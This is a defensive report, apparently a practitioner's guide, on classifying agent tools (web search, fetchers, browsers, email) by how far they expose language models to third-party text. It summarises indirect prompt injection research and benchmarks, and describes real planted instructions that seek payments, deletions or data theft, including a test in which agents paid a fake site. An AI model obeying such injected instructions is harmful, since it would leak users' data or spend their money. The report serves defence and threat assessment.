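# Agent tools that expose language models to content written by third parties, and how to classify them

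## What third-party content is and how a tool brings it to the model

A language model on its own produces text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions the model can call to search the web, read an inbox, open a file or query a database. The industry has not settled on a definition of an agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, offers a working definition: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

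Many of those tools return text that an outsider wrote, such as a web page, an email from a stranger, a bug report or a customer's note in a database field. This is third-party content, and a tool whose result can contain it is an exposing tool. A tool that reads an inbox is exposing even if the inbox has held only friendly mail for a year, because anyone who knows the address can send mail to it. Whoever sets up an agent needs to know which of its tools are exposing, because the text they return can change what the agent does next.

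### From request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when a local museum opens on Sunday and add a visit to the calendar. Before the model produces anything, the application that calls it assembles a context, which is all the text available to the model when it decides what to do next. At this point the context contains instructions from the operator (the company or person that runs the agent), a list of available tools with descriptions, and the user's request.

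The model then generates a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, here a page-fetching tool and the address of the museum's website. The application recognises the message as a tool call, checks it against any permissions the operator has set, and has the tool run outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the tool's response is then added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. The cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

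On its second pass, the model's input contains the request about Sunday and the museum's page, including any comments visitors have left below the opening hours.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a benchmark that tests agents against hostile content, write the context at step $t$ as four parts:

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\ C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{agent},t},\ C_{\text{env},t})$$

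An agent's context $C_t$ has four parts: the rules from the system and its developer, the user's request, the agent's own messages and proposed actions, and its observations of the environment, which include every tool result. The last two grow as the agent works. A function $\Gamma$ turns all four into the model's input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, which is a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Although the notation separates the four parts, the model has to infer from the sequence which passages are instructions and which are data.

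Developers label each message with a role to help the model tell who is speaking. OpenAI ranks system instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. In a later account of these rules, OpenAI still places this chain of command at their core. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

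Users sometimes want exceptions to this default. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the conventions in the project's README file, which also reaches the model as a tool result. OpenAI therefore asks the model to use judgement. It should ignore instructions that are irrelevant to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask about those that the user might have intended but that could have serious side effects. This policy is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the model, which an attacker may try to mislead, so it is useful to know beforehand which tools can bring in an attacker's text.

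Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. The host is the application the user works in, and a client inside it handles the connections. Servers are programs that offer tools, readable resources and prompt templates. One host can connect to many servers and present all their tools to the model as a single list. In a sample call from the project's post on its July 28, 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the request names a tool, "search", and passes it the query "otters". The revision removes the session that client and server used to share, so each request stands alone. This changes the traffic between programs but doesn't clear the agent's context, which may still contain a page from twenty calls ago alongside the user's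 request.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP interaction into registration, when the host learns what tools a server has; invocation, when the model calls one; and response, when the server reads external data and returns a free-form result. Third-party content normally enters at the response stage. An operator who inspects only the tool descriptions at registration has seen none of the text that will come back later, but can use the descriptions to make a good guess about where it will come from.

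### Who counts as a third party

It is useful to define a third party relative to the deployment, as anyone other than the user, the operator and the people they have chosen to trust for the task. Third-party content is text, images or other data that a third party wrote or could have altered. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a third party more broadly, as anyone other than the user and the AI. That definition works for one person with a chat assistant, but it is too coarse for an organisation because it puts the user's closest teammate in the same class as an anonymous commenter.

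The words "for the task" matter because the boundary depends on whom the user trusts for a particular job. For example, an engineer named Priya comments on an internal ticket that the export function should also include customers' phone numbers. Her teammate tells a coding agent to carry out the requests in the ticket. He has chosen to trust Priya for this job, so she is inside the boundary, and her comment is an instruction he wants the agent to follow.

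That afternoon the finance director's assistant, an agent that can read payroll records and send email, opens the same ticket to summarise the project's progress. The director wants to know what Priya wrote but has given her no say over what the assistant does, so for this agent Priya is a third party. This is true even though neither she nor her comment has changed, and it doesn't require anyone to suspect her of anything. The classification of a ticket-reading tool therefore depends on the agent using it, and a reviewer can't simply copy it from one agent to the next.

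Membership of a shared space is weak evidence of trust. Zhao and colleagues tested several routes, including a message from an unverified participant in a shared Slack channel. They treat such messages as untrusted even when the software delivers them to the model under a label that normally marks instructions. A reviewer should therefore consider who can post in the channel and ignore the application's label.

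Trusting a person can also lead to trusting the page where their instructions appear. In one of the OpenAI document's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal wiki, but an intruder has altered the page so that it also directs readers to weaken their accounts' security. The user trusted the IT department, but anyone able to edit the page could have written what the assistant received. The definition therefore extends to content that a third party could have altered. The same document suggests weighing how much the user probably knows about and controls the text. By that standard, an instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

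A user can rely on a third party for facts without authorising it to make decisions. For example, a user planning a Sunday visit to the museum believes its opening hours but has not authorised it to decide what else goes into the calendar.

### Source and medium

Zhang and colleagues distinguish the source of third-party content, which is where somebody wrote it, from the medium, which is the service or file through which the tool reaches it. Reviewers often ask whether the service is reputable when they need to know who wrote the text. A search engine can return an accurate excerpt from a page written by a stranger, who only had to publish the page and did not need to break into the search engine. Even a thorough security audit of the search company would not stop the stranger's text from reaching the model.

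Moving content does not change its source. Zhang and colleagues count text as attacker-controlled if an attacker could influence it at its origin, even when the tool later reads it from a cloned repository, an installed package or a cached response on the user's own machine. Calling such text "local" describes only where it is stored. A tool that reads files from the user's disk is an exposing tool if some of those files came from outside, as most people's downloads did.

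The distinction also means that a tool can draw on third-party content without exposing the model to it. A public bug tracker is full of strangers' writing, but a tool that returns only the number of open reports brings none of it into the context. Strangers can raise the number by filing more reports, which may matter for other reasons, but they cannot use it to send text to the model.

Two related problems need different remedies. A dishonest provider may publish a deceptive tool or change a legitimate one after people have installed it, as Gaire and colleagues describe. Preventing this requires vetting providers and their updates. A user may also attack the model directly by typing hostile instructions into the agent, and knowing whose text the tools return does not protect against that.

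### Indirect prompt injection

Third-party content is a security matter because of indirect prompt injection, in which somebody places instructions in content that an agent later reads, and the agent acts on them. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023). They pointed out that an application that retrieves text blurs the line between data and instructions, so people with no access to the application can influence it by placing text where it will retrieve it. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, so whoever had written that page could affect what the chatbot told the user.

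Third-party content can lead an agent to take harmful actions as well as give misleading answers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that leads a user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to that sender, who needs only the user's email address to do this.

Models have become better at resisting such text but are still not reliable. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 test cases on an agent called OpenClaw, using working email, chat and web accounts that they controlled. They tested the agent with each of five models from early 2026. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal was achieved. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, depending on the model. These figures are poor predictors for any other deployment because they come from one agent and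 a set of attacks the researchers chose, and developers have since released stronger models.

Zhang and colleagues classify a tool as vulnerable if it gives an outsider's text a path into the model's context in a form that could still work as an instruction. They do not require an attack to succeed against a particular model, because that result varies with the wording of the attack and the model's training. Across 20 widely used MCP servers, controlled tests confirmed such a path in 95 of 177 tools. The true count may be higher, since some of the remaining tools were unsuitable for testing. This criterion leads to some unnecessary caution because it flags tools whose text a good model would nearly always ignore, but a criterion based on attack success would need new tests whenever the model changed.

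According to OpenAI's advice on designing agents, an attacker needs both a way to get content to the model and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The risk from a tool that exposes the model to third-party content therefore depends partly on the agent's other tools.

### Five questions for each kind of tool

Zhang and colleagues score each path on four axes: how easily an attacker can write at the source, how intact the text arrives, whether the output can hold free-form language, and whether anything filters it on the way. Of the tools they examined for filtering, 92.3% passed external data on unfiltered, so a reviewer should assume that a tool has no filtering until somebody demonstrates it. The questions below turn these axes into things a reviewer can check before rating a tool, and add one about human error.

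1. Who can write to it? The answer should name the widest group able to put text where the tool reads, which may be anyone on the internet, any account holder, invited guests or a single team. The people who usually write there are often a much smaller group.

2. What does writing cost them? Publishing a web page or sending an email costs almost nothing. Other places require an account, a role or an invitation, and an outsider who has to obtain one faces more work and leaves more of a trail.

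3. Which returned fields carry their text? A ticket may come back with a number and a status that the tracker assigned, next to a title, a description and comments that people typed. Short fields count too, since a title has room for an instruction.

4. What is the narrowest result that still does the job? To plan the museum visit, the agent needs two times of day and could do without the rest of the page. Numbers, dates and fixed categories leave no room for instructions. A summary leaves less room than the full text, but an instruction can survive it.

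5. Which classification mistake is common, and how does it show? With a file reader, for example, reviewers may record the tool as internal because the disk belongs to the user. The error comes to light when the log of tool results contains a paragraph that nobody in the organisation wrote.

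## What agents gain from reading content that others wrote

An agent without exposing tools cannot receive a stranger's instructions through a tool result, but it also cannot do much of the work that people want from agents. An agent that triages bug reports has to read what users wrote, because a count of open reports won't show which ones describe the same fault. Answering mail also requires reading it. To compare two kettles, an agent needs the sellers' descriptions and usually some buyers' reviews, and to research a question, it needs pages that other people wrote. To review a contribution to a software project, it needs the contributor's code, including any comments in it.

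People already give agents everyday tasks. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a journalist who has covered cybersecurity for years describes using agents to triage email, fill out expense reports and make hair appointments, despite having been wary of giving them access to files, browser and apps. People also use AI to shop. According to PYMNTS's *The New AI Handshake*, 29.6% of consumers who used AI for at least one personal task in March 2026 used it to find links to products, although that figure covers AI tools in general and not only agents.

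### Fact, data and instruction

How much a stranger's text can affect depends on what the agent uses it for.

Sometimes the agent only reports the content as fact. For example, a user asks what buyers dislike about a kettle, and the agent answers that several found the lid stiff. A dishonest review can mislead the user, but the task requires the agent only to read the reviews and answer.

Content can also supply data for a later step. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email. The user chose the action, but the email supplies the amount and the account number. Whoever wrote the email chose those values, so a forged bill can do harm even if it contains no instructions for the agent to follow.

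In other cases the user wants the agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, such as a library's setup guide or a fix that a maintainer described in a bug thread. The user trusts the guide's writers only to explain how to install the library. The tool that fetches the guide may also return comments from readers whom the user hasn't chosen to trust.

One job can involve all three uses. An agent reviewing a contribution may report what the code does, copy a ticket number into its review and run the tests that the contributor recommends. A reviewer classifying a tool should record each use separately, because some uses need more of the original content than others. For example, a tool can return a bill's amount as a number, but it has to keep the instructions in a setup guide.

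### What developers publish and what they install

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the tools that developers offer to agents through public MCP servers. He searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, an online registry. After removing duplicates and unstarred entries, he used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code. He kept only servers that defined their tools clearly. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

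The same model then classified each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email. To check these classifications, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
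|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools are for reading, but most downloads are of tools for acting. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

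Downloads are a rough measure of use. They count installations, not how often an agent calls a tool, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. He counts each installation as one download of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading tickets and nine for editing them, each installation adds nine action downloads, even if the person who installed it only reads tickets. The figures leave out ready-made connectors in chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

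Perception tools and exposing tools are different categories that overlap, so the table does not show that agents are reading less. A tool that reads the thermometer in a user's greenhouse is a perception tool, but it returns no third-party writing. Browser automation counts as action because it clicks and types, but it can also return the text of any page it opens. The growth in action tools has therefore probably increased agents' exposure to third-party content. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter manipulative instructions when it can reach the open web.

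Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, a defence that monitors an agent's tool calls, classify tools in a way closer to what a reviewer needs. They use one class for tools that retrieve data outsiders may influence, a second for tools that retrieve data the system manages itself, and a third for tools with outside effects. In an email client, reading attachments falls in the first, untrusted class and listing contacts in the second, trusted one. The division fits a browser tool less well, since it both returns strangers' text and acts on websites.

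### Access that consumers have granted

Consumers most often give agents access to email (36%), according to a survey quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%) and calendars (27%) come next, followed by health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%). The first five can all expose an agent to text that other people wrote, including shared documents in cloud storage and calendar invitations.

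The survey comes from *2026: The State of Consumer AI*, a report by Menlo Ventures, which describes itself as a venture capital firm that invests in AI (Menlo Ventures, 2025). The firm has a particular interest in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The web page of its companion report on business use, *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on going public, signed "From your partners at Menlo Ventures". The firm stands to gain if agents look popular and widely trusted, which is a reason to check its figures against a source without that stake.

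TechRadar's article doesn't describe the sample or make clear whether the percentages refer to all consumers or only to people who use agents. The previous edition, *2025* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), drew on a nationally representative survey of 5,031 US adults, but the new one may have used a different group. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of 7,675 people, which found that only 8% of US adults use agentic AI. Unless the two surveys define agents very differently, 36% of all adults cannot have connected one to their email, so the Menlo figures more likely describe people who already use agents. If so, more than a third of those users have given an agent access to their email, including messages from strangers.

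### The cost of refusing the content

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures what agents lose when a defence stops them from using content that others wrote. Its 60 tasks are divided equally between shopping, work on GitHub and daily life. The tasks are open-ended, so the agent cannot work out every step from the user's request and has to revise its plan as it goes. For example, when an agent tries to pay more than $500, the bank sends it a message saying that it must first verify the account with a one-time code from the user's inbox.

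The bank's message is a helpful third-party instruction. Every task has at least one such instruction that the agent must encounter to finish. In another case, the user says John has sent an email about updating a repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. AgentDojo, an earlier and widely used benchmark, has few such tasks. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring the agent to replan, so a defence could ignore every outside instruction and still score well.

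They paired the tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 test cases. They put the hostile text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page. The results below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Utility | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
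| DRIFT, which plans first and checks later departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| ProtectAI, which filters out suspected injections | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside content, then controls where data may flow as the program runs. An email can supply a value to the program but cannot add a step. Li and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model they tested. ProtectAI's filter did almost as badly because it could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

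Other papers report CaMeL's zero by citing this result. Sequeira and Iqbal cite it when they compare their design with earlier ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for these defences, also cites it. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn, on the grounds that CaMeL would need extensive policies for each group of tasks.

The result is good evidence that a fixed plan fails when a job depends on instructions the agent has yet to read. Li and colleagues designed every task to have this property, so the result offers little evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary work. They acknowledge that CaMeL kept high utility on AgentDojo, where most tasks do not depend on such instructions. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have scored lower. In real use, an agent could ask the user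 to approve an unplanned step.

The way the researchers set up CaMeL may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* classifies the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In 12 the action itself is open, in 30 only its details are, and the other 18 are fully specified. CaMeL plans from the request, so one might expect it to complete a few of those 18. It may have failed because of surprises such as one-time codes or because it lacked suitable policies, but we can't tell which from the scores.

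The 0% attack rate is weak evidence of how well CaMeL would protect a working agent, because an agent that completes none of its tasks gives an attacker little to hijack.

Less rigid designs appear to interfere less with legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry learns from earlier legitimate runs which sequences of tool calls are normal and where their values usually come from, then checks each new action against those patterns. Sequeira and Iqbal report that it allowed about 95% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of successful injections across AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined. An allowed run may still fail to complete its task, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's zero. The approach also needs a history of legitimate runs, which a new agent doesn't have.

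An operator could instead let the agent read everything and rely on the model to resist attacks. Without any added defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, and attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to the scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time. Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against recent models, so the higher rates that Zhao and colleagues measured are a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve.

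### Removing, narrowing or keeping a tool

An operator who finds an exposing tool can remove it, narrow what it returns, or keep it as it is and classify it.

Removing a tool makes sense when none of the agent's jobs need it. An agent that answers questions from a company's own price list doesn't need a web search tool that came with the same server. After removing a tool, the operator should check the ones that remain, since a browser can open the same pages as a page-fetching tool. If the operator removes a tool that people need, a user who wants a page summarised may paste it into the chat. The page then arrives inside the user's own message, where the model may find it harder to tell the user's words from the page's text.

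Narrowing works best for content that the agent uses as fact or data. A bill-paying agent could receive only an amount and a due date, and choose the payee from a list the user has approved. A ticket reader could return only comments by chosen authors. Narrowing also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that sees only the amount and due date won't notice a line showing that the supplier has charged twice for the same month.

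When the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, narrowing what the tool returns usually removes the part the agent needs. Narrowing also works badly for bug triage, because the detail that identifies a fault could be in any sentence of the report. In both cases the operator should keep the tool, record it as exposing and note which job requires the full text. If the agent later stops doing that job, whoever reviews the record will know they can remove the tool.

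## Web search, page fetching and browsing tools

An agent usually reads the web through one or more of three tools. A search tool takes a query and returns a list of results. A fetcher takes a URL and returns the page. A browser loads the page, runs its scripts and lets the agent click and type. Operators often record all three as "web access", although the tools differ greatly in how much third-party text reaches the model and in what the agent can do after reading it.

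For every unrestricted web tool, the answer to the first of the five questions, who can write to it, is anyone who can publish a page. The answers to the other four depend on the tool.

### Search tools

A typical search tool returns about ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of a sentence or two. The search company decides the order, but most of the words come from the pages. Each publisher writes its own title, and the snippet usually comes from the page's text or from a description in its metadata, which visitors don't normally see. Some search tools also return long extracts, and a reviewer should treat those as page-fetching tools.

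Publishing a page is easy, but getting an agent to find it is harder, because the page has to rank well for the agent's query. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns in which attackers had worked on their pages' search ranking. One site posed as documentation for a Python library, and another imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The library was fake, so few legitimate pages would have competed for its name. Ranking is therefore a weaker barrier for unusual queries.

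The pages a search tool leads an agent to read next probably matter more than the few words the tool returns. If the agent always fetches the first result, anyone who can get a page ranked first can make the agent read it.

### Page fetchers

A page-fetching tool can expose the model to a whole page of third-party text. How easily an attacker can exploit this depends partly on where the URL comes from. If the user supplies it, the attacker has to get text onto that particular page. If the agent follows a link from a search result or another page, the attacker may have chosen the URL too.

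The text a fetching tool returns can differ from what a visitor to the page sees. A page's code may contain developers' comments, descriptions meant for search engines, structured data such as a price in a standard format, and passages that the page's styling hides. Some tools return all of this. Others reduce the page to plain text, which normally removes the comments and metadata but may keep the hidden passages.

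In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They used about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two services that index internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Slightly more than half (7,887) were in response headers, the technical fields a server sends along with a page. A fetcher that passes on only the page itself drops these headers. The other instructions were in ordinary page elements (4,608), structured data (1,996), code comments (675) and metadata (221). Only eight were in page titles, which nearly every search tool returns.

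About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a person looking at the page, but the proportion depends on the sample. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, reports that 37.8% of the planted text found by the team's own monitoring was in plain view. A filter for hidden text would help with either sample but could miss much of the planted text in the second. A reviewer who opens a page in a browser and sees nothing odd should still read the logged tool result, which shows what the model received.

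The format of the result also affects how models respond. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 pages, each with a different planted instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them in four formats.

| Format of the page | Runs in which the model followed the planted instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot from a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
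| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think this happens because plain text loses the signs that a passage was hidden or stood apart from the article. The figures for page code and full responses support this only weakly, because many of those pages were too long for some models, which then produced no usable answer. The snapshot figure supports it better, since few of those runs failed. If they are right, a fetcher that returns plain text should remove hidden passages before it discards the code that identifies them. The models only had to write a summary, so the experiment didn't measure how often an agent with tools would have acted on the instructions.

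### Browsers

A browser runs a page's scripts before returning its content, and those scripts may load reviews, advertisements or messages that were not in the original code. Unit 42 also found planted instructions that scripts assembled only after the page was opened. A fetcher that downloads the code without running it would not normally return that text in readable form.

Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's guidance for people who build browser agents, warns that these agents can work inside the user's logged-in session. This lets more people write to the agent. A browser logged in to a messaging site, for example, can return a stranger's private message, which is not on the open web. If an operator withholds an email tool but leaves the browser logged in to webmail, the model can still read the user's email.

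The login also increases what the agent can do. A tool that fetches only public pages cannot access the user's shop account, while a logged-in browser may be able to place an order through it. Running the browser in a profile with no saved logins removes both problems but also prevents the agent from checking the user's own orders or bookings.

Developers usually offer a browser to the agent as a set of separate tools, some of which expose the model to very little third-party content. If a click tool returns only a confirmation that the click succeeded, no page text reaches the model. Another developer's click tool may return a snapshot of the newly opened page, which exposes the model as much as a page fetcher would. Both tools may be named "click", so a reviewer has to look at a sample result. Zhang and colleagues, whose sample included browser automation, likewise judged each tool separately.

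Some click tools return short results that still contain text written by the site, such as the new page's title or a pop-up message. A click that returns only a confirmation can also be harmful, since it may have submitted a form. The classification should record that risk under what the tool can do, separately from the content it brings in.

Some browsing tools let the agent supply a short program, which the browser runs in the page and whose result it returns. The program might count the reviews on a page and return a number, or it might return their full text. It can also press buttons and submit forms in the user's session. Unless something outside the model restricts the programs, a reviewer should classify such a tool by the most it can return and do.

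The last two of the five questions, answered below for web tools, are what the narrowest useful result is and which classification mistake is most common.

| Tool | Narrowest result that often suffices | Common mistake | How the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Titles and addresses, without snippets | Treating the search company as the author | Logged snippets contain text from sites nobody has vetted |
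| Fetcher | Named fields, such as a price | Checking only the visible page | The log contains text that a visitor cannot see |
| Browser | A confirmation after an action, or one chosen element when reading | Recording the browser only as an action tool because it clicks and types | The result of a click contains page text |

### Several authors on one page

Even on a well-known shop's website, the page for a kettle contains text from many authors. The shop wrote the delivery terms, a seller wrote the description and buyers wrote the reviews. An advertiser may have supplied the banner, and an embedded video may include a title and caption from another company's site. A page-fetching tool can return all of this as one block of text under the shop's address.

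Chrome for Developers warns that a response from an otherwise trustworthy site may include malicious instructions in material such as user comments. For example, an online shop's good reputation is good evidence about its delivery terms but much weaker evidence about its customer reviews, which the shop may check for insults and fake ratings but not for instructions to an agent. The page's layout doesn't establish who wrote each part, since a customer or seller can imitate the shop's own notices.

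Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 12,075 planted instructions in their Common Crawl sample by author. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them, contributors such as job advertisers wrote 17.6%, and commenters wrote 1.8%. These percentages understate the role of outsiders, because an operator can repeat one instruction across thousands of pages. Contributors or commenters wrote the instructions on 106 of the 285 affected sites. The sample also contains little from social media or from pages behind a login, where users write most of the text.

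An operator who wants the agent to read only text the shop wrote needs a tool that returns selected parts of the page, because approving the shop's address could also let in text written by others.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

There are several ways to limit a web tool, and each one costs the agent something.

| Design | Whose text can still arrive | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
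| Open fetcher | Anyone who can publish a page | Nothing |
| List of allowed sites | The sites' operators and everyone they let write there | Useful pages on other sites |
| Curated index of reviewed copies | The authors of the reviewed pages | Recent changes and pages nobody has reviewed |
| Extracted fields only | Whoever supplies the values, within each field's format | Anything that has no field |

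Chrome for Developers recommends restricting an agent to sites relevant to the user's task. For the kettle, that might mean two shops and a consumer magazine. A list made for one task can be much shorter than a permanent list for every task, but somebody has to choose the sites before the agent starts. If the agent can add sites as it reads, text on a page may cause it to add another.

An allowlist mainly hinders unusual requests. For example, the only explanation of a rare software fault may be on a hobbyist's blog that isn't on the list. The operator also has to maintain the list and handle requests for exceptions. If this takes too long, people may add very broad entries, such as an entire hosting service, which would let the agent read pages written by anyone with an account there.

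There is some evidence for choosing sites by popularity. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular sites, with a sharp increase beyond the top 100,000. But some categories, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even near the top of the ranking. Many outsiders can post on these sites, so a list of popular sites gives less protection there.

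A curated index goes further by storing copies of pages that someone has reviewed, so an outsider who later changes the original page cannot change the copy. With an ordinary allowed-site list, a page can change after it is approved. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the affected pages from a year earlier and found no planted instruction in about a third of them. A reviewer who approved those pages then could not have seen the instructions added later. An index avoids this problem, but it is a poor source for information that changes often, such as prices or opening hours, and every update needs another review.

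A tool that returns only extracted fields leaves the least room for instructions from the page, provided the fields have strict formats. A price can be a number and availability a yes or no. A product name is riskier because it is free text. The tool also has to enforce the formats in ordinary code, especially if it uses another model to read the page, since the page's text might mislead that model too.

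Strict formats don't make the values true. In the first campaign Zscaler described, the fake documentation site listed a $3 licence in its structured data. An extraction tool could have returned that price accurately, even though the user didn't need the licence.

Restricting what an agent reads can also remove the evidence that would expose a fraud. In Zscaler's test of 26 models, none accepted a fake DeBank site as trustworthy when the genuine site was also supplied. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. Operators who restrict an agent's reading should therefore make sure it still receives a reliable source for the facts it has to check.

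### Planted instructions on the open web

Researchers scanning public websites have found many instructions aimed at AI systems, but these scans measure only how often people plant such text, not whether the attacks succeed. For an attack to succeed, an agent has to read the text and its model has to follow it. For most serious harm, the agent also needs a tool that can carry out the instruction and no control that stops it.

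*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) reports the largest scans. Google's researchers searched several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. They matched common phrases, used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. The snapshots cover mostly static sites in English and leave out most social media, as well as sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

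Many of the instructions Google found were pranks, requests for AI systems to add context to their summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away, rather than attacks on users. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files. Google judged these attempts unsophisticated and thought that most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts behind this figure, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so some of the increase could come from scanning more pages. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest, but an operator can't use it to estimate how likely an agent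 is to encounter a malicious page.

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 pages in their Common Crawl sample, or about eight pages per million addresses. The instructions were often defensive. Across all their sources, more than 4,000 were meant to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, while only 13 were meant to obtain confidential data. However, an agent doesn't visit pages at random, and an attacker may try to get a malicious page to the top of search results.

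Both teams searched for known phrases, a method that produces false matches and also misses some planted text. Articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so Khodayari and colleagues rejected more than half of their initial Common Crawl matches. Such a search can miss unfamiliar wording, text in images and pages that show instructions only to AI agents, so the counts are a lower bound on planted text.

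Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026) describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites by searching for familiar injection phrases. Four were in code comments, four in hidden passages, one in metadata and one in visible text. They included instructions to make a $5,000 payment, delete files and write a poem about corn. Sewani says every case ends in a real-world action, but he documents no agent that took one. He also doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint examined, so the ten cases can't be used to estimate how common such payloads are.

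We also can't add these cases to those in other reports, because some appear in more than one. The site that sought $5,000 is also in Unit 42's list, and a site selling running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement with planted text meant to get it approved by AI systems that review advertisements, but knows of no confirmed success against a system in use. Forcepoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell products that block such pages, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

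Zscaler's findings from July 2026 come closer to showing a successful attack because the company tested an agent on the pages it had found. The agent could browse and make payments without a spending limit, in an isolated environment with no real money at risk. It paid the fake documentation site when running on 4 of the 26 models: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows that a page already on the web could lead some models to pay if an operator gave them that much freedom. Requiring user approval for payments could have prevented this.

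The test does not show that anyone's agent lost money. The cryptocurrency account named on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The site also asked human visitors to pay. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes unauthorised payments and financial losses to the campaigns. That summary is labelled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report documents agent payments only in its test.

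## Email, chat and calendar tools

An email's sender chooses who receives it, so someone who wants to put text in front of a particular person's agent can write straight to the inbox the agent reads. They don't need a high search ranking, as they might with a web page, which an agent reads only after a search, a link or a user has led to it. The email may sit in the inbox for months until a search for something else brings it up. Chat messages and calendar invitations are also sent directly to the user, though fewer people can usually send them.

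### Who can write to the user

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it at almost no cost, and many work addresses follow a pattern, so a stranger can guess them from employees' names.

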